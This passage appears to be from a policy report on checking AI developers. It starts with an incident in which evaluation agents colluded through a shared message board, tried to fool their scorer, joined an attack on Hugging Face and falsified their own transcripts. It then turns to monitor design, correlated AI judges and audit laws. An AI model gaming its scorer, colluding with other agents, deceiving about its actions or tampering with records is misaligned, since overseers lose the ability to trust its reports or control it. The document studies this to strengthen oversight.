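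The evaluation measured how well models could exploit flaws in software, so OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour became more common during training.

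About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The decision on 27 June looks like the clearest missed opportunity. The responders already knew that agents were using the service as a message board, but OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand the board's significance even in early July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

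Stopping the evaluation in June might only have delayed the attack. When evaluations resumed after the July repairs, agents had a new message board within about a day. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about but had not changed the models' tendency to look for others.

The target of the attack stopped it without knowing whose agents were carrying it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

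### Agents that interfered with their own records

Many of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to change what it would see. In fact, OpenAI had not set up its scorer to read transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which an agent had made part of the record show something that had not happened. All were small, obvious tests of the technique. They found no subtler or larger falsification, but they couldn't rule it out.

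OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding. One possible explanation is that the agents never edited the stored logs, but put false information into them as they were being written. Even if that is right, someone reading the transcript would be misled.

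OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It adds that its customer products have safeguards these agents lacked. When it later ran its review model on a sample of the agents' work, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions. This suggests a checker from the same developer can catch blatant misbehaviour. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test, and it had not been using the review model on these agents during the incident.

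### Investigating AI agents with AI agents

METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident separately from their pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the scope as only that week. The investigators could not examine the May incidents or OpenAI's safeguards and response, so they did not assess why its staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

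The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. About 5% of the attacking agents had been running the same model. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied for free.

The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, when an attacker submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

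Wijk and colleagues did not catch the analysis agents lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. I think they were right to use it and to warn readers about it plainly. Their main findings don't all depend on trusting the agents' judgement, because they also had the agents' actual messages, but their descriptions of motives are less certain.

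### Keep the system away from its scorer and its logs

An AI system should not be able to write to the program that scores it or to the records of what it did, just as a cashier should not be able to change the accounting records. The July incident is strong evidence that capable agents will try to break this rule, at least when they face impossible tasks.

There is less evidence about how to enforce the rule. Storing the log on a separate computer prevents an agent from editing it later, but doesn't help if the agent can falsify the information before it arrives. The log should therefore include evidence from outside the agent's computer, such as the network's record of the agent's connections. If the two records disagree, a person should investigate.

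Vaid's results suggest extending the rule to records that agents share. Agents usually need to read each other's work, but they can wait until a checker has examined it. Holding new work in a separate place until it passes hidden tests would delay a team slightly and might prevent much of the copying of cheats.

### Choose checkers that miss different things

Choosing a checker from a different model family is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Li and colleagues give good reason to avoid a judge closely related to the model that wrote the training data. But choosing a different family does much less to prevent shared mistakes.

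Suppose two judges each miss 20% of faults. If the correlation between their misses is *φ*, both miss a fault with probability 0.04 + 0.16*φ*. This formula serves the same purpose as the earlier common-cause formula, but uses a correlation that researchers have measured. The table applies the correlations from two studies, neither of which was about safety faults.

| Source of the correlation | Both miss, same family | Both miss, different families |
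| --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| *SynthAVE* | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Unrelated misses, for comparison | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Pairing models from different families helps a little in both cases, but the two models are still far from independent. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also reports that models from different families still share some errors.

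It would be better to measure directly how often AI judges miss the same faults. An evaluator could give several candidate judges a set of transcripts with known faults, including some from models with deliberately hidden behaviours, and choose judges that miss different faults. The evaluator would need to repeat the test when a developer updates a judge.

The checker's model family matters more when the risk is deliberate abuse. If an executive had made a developer's models secretly loyal to that executive, a checker from the same developer might share that loyalty, while a competitor's model probably wouldn't. But developers won't want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An outside evaluator could instead run a model with published weights on the developer's own computers, though that model may be somewhat less capable.

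### Have people re-check a random sample

Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of AI judges, which supports keeping people involved. The experience of the Hugging Face investigators also supports this, because they found errors in their agents' work that the agents had not reported. Li and colleagues provide limited direct evidence from one test on answers that people had already judged, in which correcting an AI judge with a separate set of examples reduced its bias from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points.

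People who check the agents' work should choose their sample at random. In the July investigation, the analysis agents picked out most of the passages that people then read. Reading such a sample can show whether the agents described those passages correctly, but it reveals little about what the agents overlooked.

Random checks also need to be fairly large. If people re-check *n* random items and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. Sixty clean items would put it below 5%, and 300 would put it below 1%. But a transcript of two million tokens would take about 100 hours to read, so reading 300 such transcripts would take one person about 15 years of full-time work.

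People could instead check 300 claims from the AI's analysis against the passages that support them, and read random stretches of the original transcripts to look for omissions. Even this may be slow, because Wijk and colleagues found short extracts hard to interpret without a lot of context. A developer that wants people to check its AI checkers therefore has to allow time for this before a release and keep its agents' records in a form people can understand.

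## Which separations does the law require?

Developers adopted most of the checks described so far voluntarily, and they can drop most of them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that no law requires third-party evaluation of the most advanced models.

Without a legal minimum, evaluators have to accept whatever time they can get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got only four and reduced the scope of its tests. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws to require these evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

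### How banks check their models

Banks have had official guidance on independent checks of their models since 2011. A model here is a statistical formula, such as one that predicts how many borrowers will fail to repay. Before a bank relies on a model, validators examine its assumptions and data and test how well it predicts real outcomes. If it predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will fail to repay and 5% do, the validators may ask for changes. The 2011 guidance generally called for validators who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed.

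American regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps its central idea, "effective challenge". The people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Outside evaluators of AI usually lack this standing. Internal auditors check whether the validators' work is rigorous, but don't repeat it.

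The new guidance is less demanding about who reports to whom. Under it, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its departments. That is reasonable up to a point, since a separate department can still approve everything it sees. But it takes an inspector much longer to judge whether a review was rigorous than to check an organisation chart.

The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based than the old one.

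The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's formula for predicting defaults but not an AI agent that negotiates with borrowers. The regulators still expect banks to apply their general risk controls to the excluded systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of America's national banks, says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI.

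### Europe's high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but Article 43 lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps decide who gets credit. The provider usually checks its own system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

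Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the main exception. Their providers may assess the systems themselves only if they have fully applied EU-recognised technical standards. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. AI inside products such as medical devices goes through the product's own assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

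Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and bars them from selling consulting that would compromise their judgement. Annex VII gives them access to the training and test data and, if they can't verify that the system complies any other way, to the trained model. If the training data is at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

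This is much better access to data than outside evaluators of leading models usually get. However, the provider can choose any notified body, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems such as hiring software and on 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and national governments backed new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

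### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but does not require an outsider to do the evaluations.

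Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code goes further, because signatories promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through a full assessment, or if they search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find suitable evaluators. The second exemption could matter a lot because so few qualified evaluators are available. When neither exemption applies, the developer still chooses the evaluators.

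Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, the summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, among other things. A reader might learn from the summary that a developer had copied a newspaper's archive, but probably not that it had trained its model on tasks the model could pass by editing the tests.

Article 92 creates a stronger check by allowing the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can do this if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

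*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) examines the Commission's March 2026 draft rules for these evaluations. Under the draft, the Commission could demand access to a model's weights, the computers it runs on, and anything the developer's own employees can use. It could also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. As written, the rules would give the Commission at least as much access as METR has at Anthropic, and the developer could not refuse it by declining to renew a contract.

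Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, explains why such access matters. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing.

The draft is weaker on the experts' own independence. Under it, the Commission is to consider the experts' ties to a developer over the previous 12 months, but the experts do not have to declare conflicts of interest. The draft also leaves out some important ties, such as research funding and free computing. The EU's medicines agency, by comparison, restricts experts who have worked for the industry in the past three years.

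Uuk would phase in strict rules, because adopting them immediately would exclude too many of the people who understand these models. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from a developer. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. In both periods, they would have to wait a year after an evaluation before working for a developer. This seems a sensible compromise, but the first evaluations would have the weakest protection against bias, and they are likely to set expectations for later ones.

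The draft has no rule on publishing results either. An evaluation could be independent, thorough and almost invisible to the public.

### An executive order and an accord

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary testing. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it in August 2024, and Perez notes that the government had extended the arrangement to Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026.

Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added another voluntary scheme. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a secret benchmark of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The order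 states that nothing in this scheme authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. (The government's order to Anthropic ten days later used export controls instead.)

The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developer would not count as a covered model. Outsiders can't easily judge the rest of the scheme. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework it agreed with leading developers in August, and that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

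The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, goes beyond hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
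- an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them

This is close to the three lines model, with an outsider added. But the accord has no legal force, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company can therefore each pick their own auditor. Amazon and Microsoft are not among these six companies, although Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting.

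*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to each form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their controls. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and each company writes its own standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on board oversight is weaker still. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January.

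The administration may also influence which auditors the companies hire. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials have distrusted the groups best suited to this work, partly because of their ties to effective altruism. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House might prefer a large consulting firm that knows less about dangerous models.

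### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require outside audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

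The bill's duties depend on the developer's size, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains. Revenue and AI spending are totals over three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly audit |
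| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Each large developer has to publish a safety framework with its own risk limits. The auditor would check whether the developer has followed the framework, and the verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. If test-editing were one of the risks in the framework, the auditor would check whether the developer had kept to its 2% limit, and the verifier would judge whether 2% was low enough.

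Large developers not classed as very large would have no verifier. One of them could raise its limit from 2% to 10%, release the model, and publish a justification up to 30 days after the change. The audit might then find that the company had followed its framework. Government rules on the minimum content of frameworks could prevent the worst abuses.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the developer hire and pay the auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. An auditor could still fear losing next year's contract. The bill would also give the auditor a right of access to records, systems and staff, which no evaluator in the United States now has by law.

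The bill is unclear about how much of an audit report the government would see. The section on audits requires the developer to send officials a redacted report, but the general rule on redactions requires it to send them an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. If Congress passes the bill, it should require the unredacted copy, because an official who has read the whole report can tell whether the redactions are fair.

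Verifiers would have a stronger position than auditors. They would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not hide a bad report from the government. They would also have to disclose any important limits on their access. A verifier whose clients' models turn out to be unsafe could lose its licence, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That rule would give verifiers a good reason to report faults, but perhaps also to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

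The standard that verifiers apply is much vaguer. They must decide whether a developer has reduced risks enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that a model that speeds up medical research justifies a fairly large risk, and hire a verifier that agreed. Supporters of licensed verifiers want elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable, but this standard leaves much of that decision to the verifier.

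The process would also be slow. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the government would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, so the duty would start in mid-2028 at the earliest, unless officials moved faster than the bill requires.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reports that safety advocates consider it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

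### What the states require

State laws already in force concentrate on disclosure. Under California's S.B. 53, which has applied since January 2026, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any third-party evaluations (Law Commentary, *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*). A developer with no such evaluations could presumably comply by saying so. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers who disclose significant risks and lets the state's attorney general seek fines (California Governor's Office, 2025).

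New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from Fathom, argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Fathom promotes licensed verifiers as an alternative, but the description fits a law under which a company publishes its own assessment.

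California began to regulate AI auditors on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. According to CIO Dive, S.B. 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and A.B. 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. Ramos reports that the governor's office calls these the first such standards in the country. NPR found a few weeks later that no law required third-party evaluation, so the new laws seem to regulate auditors without making developers hire them. They could still help a company looking for an auditor under the White House accord, because it could choose from a list of people who had met a public standard.

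Federal law could remove some of these rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A related proposal would suspend state laws on how companies build models, and Saxena reports that this would include A.B. 2013, the California law on training-data summaries. Replacing many state rules with one national audit makes sense if the audit is stronger. If Congress passed only the proposal to suspend state laws, outsiders would lose information and get nothing in return.

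### China and the Paris Call

China requires a check by an outsider that the developer doesn't choose. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public, it must normally complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, whose officials test the model's answers. A 2024 technical standard also requires people to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must pass.

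Much of this concerns political censorship, though the standard also covers discrimination and privacy. A model could pass every question about forbidden topics and still have a hidden objective. China's system still shows that a government can make developers submit to outside tests before release, and that an evaluator the developer can't choose may serve the government's interests rather than the public's.

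International commitments are weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The Next Web reports that the call commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

### When the government is also a customer

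Democratic governments can have conflicting interests as well. Executive Order 14409 commits the US government to promoting AI, directs officials to help agencies and hospitals get access to the best models, and has the NSA test those models. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. On the day of the White House accord, Trump unveiled a government chatbot and promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

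Being a customer can make a government a better evaluator, because an agency that plans to rely on a model has a strong reason to find out whether an attacker could take control of it. The agency has less reason to check whether the model could harm other people, and an intelligence agency may want the hacking ability that makes a model dangerous. Promoting AI is harder to reconcile with evaluating it, because a bad result embarrasses the officials who championed the technology. The United States broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict.

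Secrecy makes this conflict harder to detect. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework, arguing that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews AI models. The government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since developers could train on them, but that doesn't justify hiding who decides, what happens after a bad result, or how often it has found one.

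The EU's AI Act deals with one such conflict fairly well. If police or immigration authorities want a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisor assesses it instead of a notified body chosen by the provider. Under Article 74, that supervisor is generally the data protection regulator, which doesn't answer to the police. The FRONTIER Act deals with conflicts less well. It would have an official in the Commerce Department license the verifiers, although promoting American business is part of that department's job. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry, but the bill doesn't require them to report on independence from the government.

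The table shows who would check each function under these regimes. "Self" means the developer itself, "chosen" means an outsider the developer chooses, and "not chosen" means an outsider it doesn't choose. A dash means the regime has no specific check.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Training data | Evaluation | Audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US bank guidance (excludes generative AI) | Unenforceable guidance | Self | Self | Self |
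| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | Law, with main duties delayed | Self | Self | Self |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems without recognised standards | Law, with main duties delayed | Chosen; not chosen for police and immigration | Chosen; not chosen for police and immigration | Chosen; not chosen for police and immigration |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Law | Self, with a public summary | Self; not chosen if the AI Office steps in | Not chosen, if the AI Office investigates |
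| EU code of practice | Voluntary | – | Chosen, with exceptions | Self |
| Executive Order 14,409 | Voluntary for developers | – | Not chosen; hacking only | – |
| White House accord | Voluntary | – | Self and chosen | Chosen |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | – | Self; chosen for very large developers | Chosen |
| California S.B. 53 | Law | – | Self | Self |
| California A.B. 2013 | Law | Self, with a public summary | – | – |
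| California S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405 | Law, but apparently optional for developers | – | Chosen | Chosen |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | – | Self | Self |
| China's chatbot rules | Law | Self, against a state standard | Self and not chosen | – |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | – | Chosen, "where appropriate" | – |
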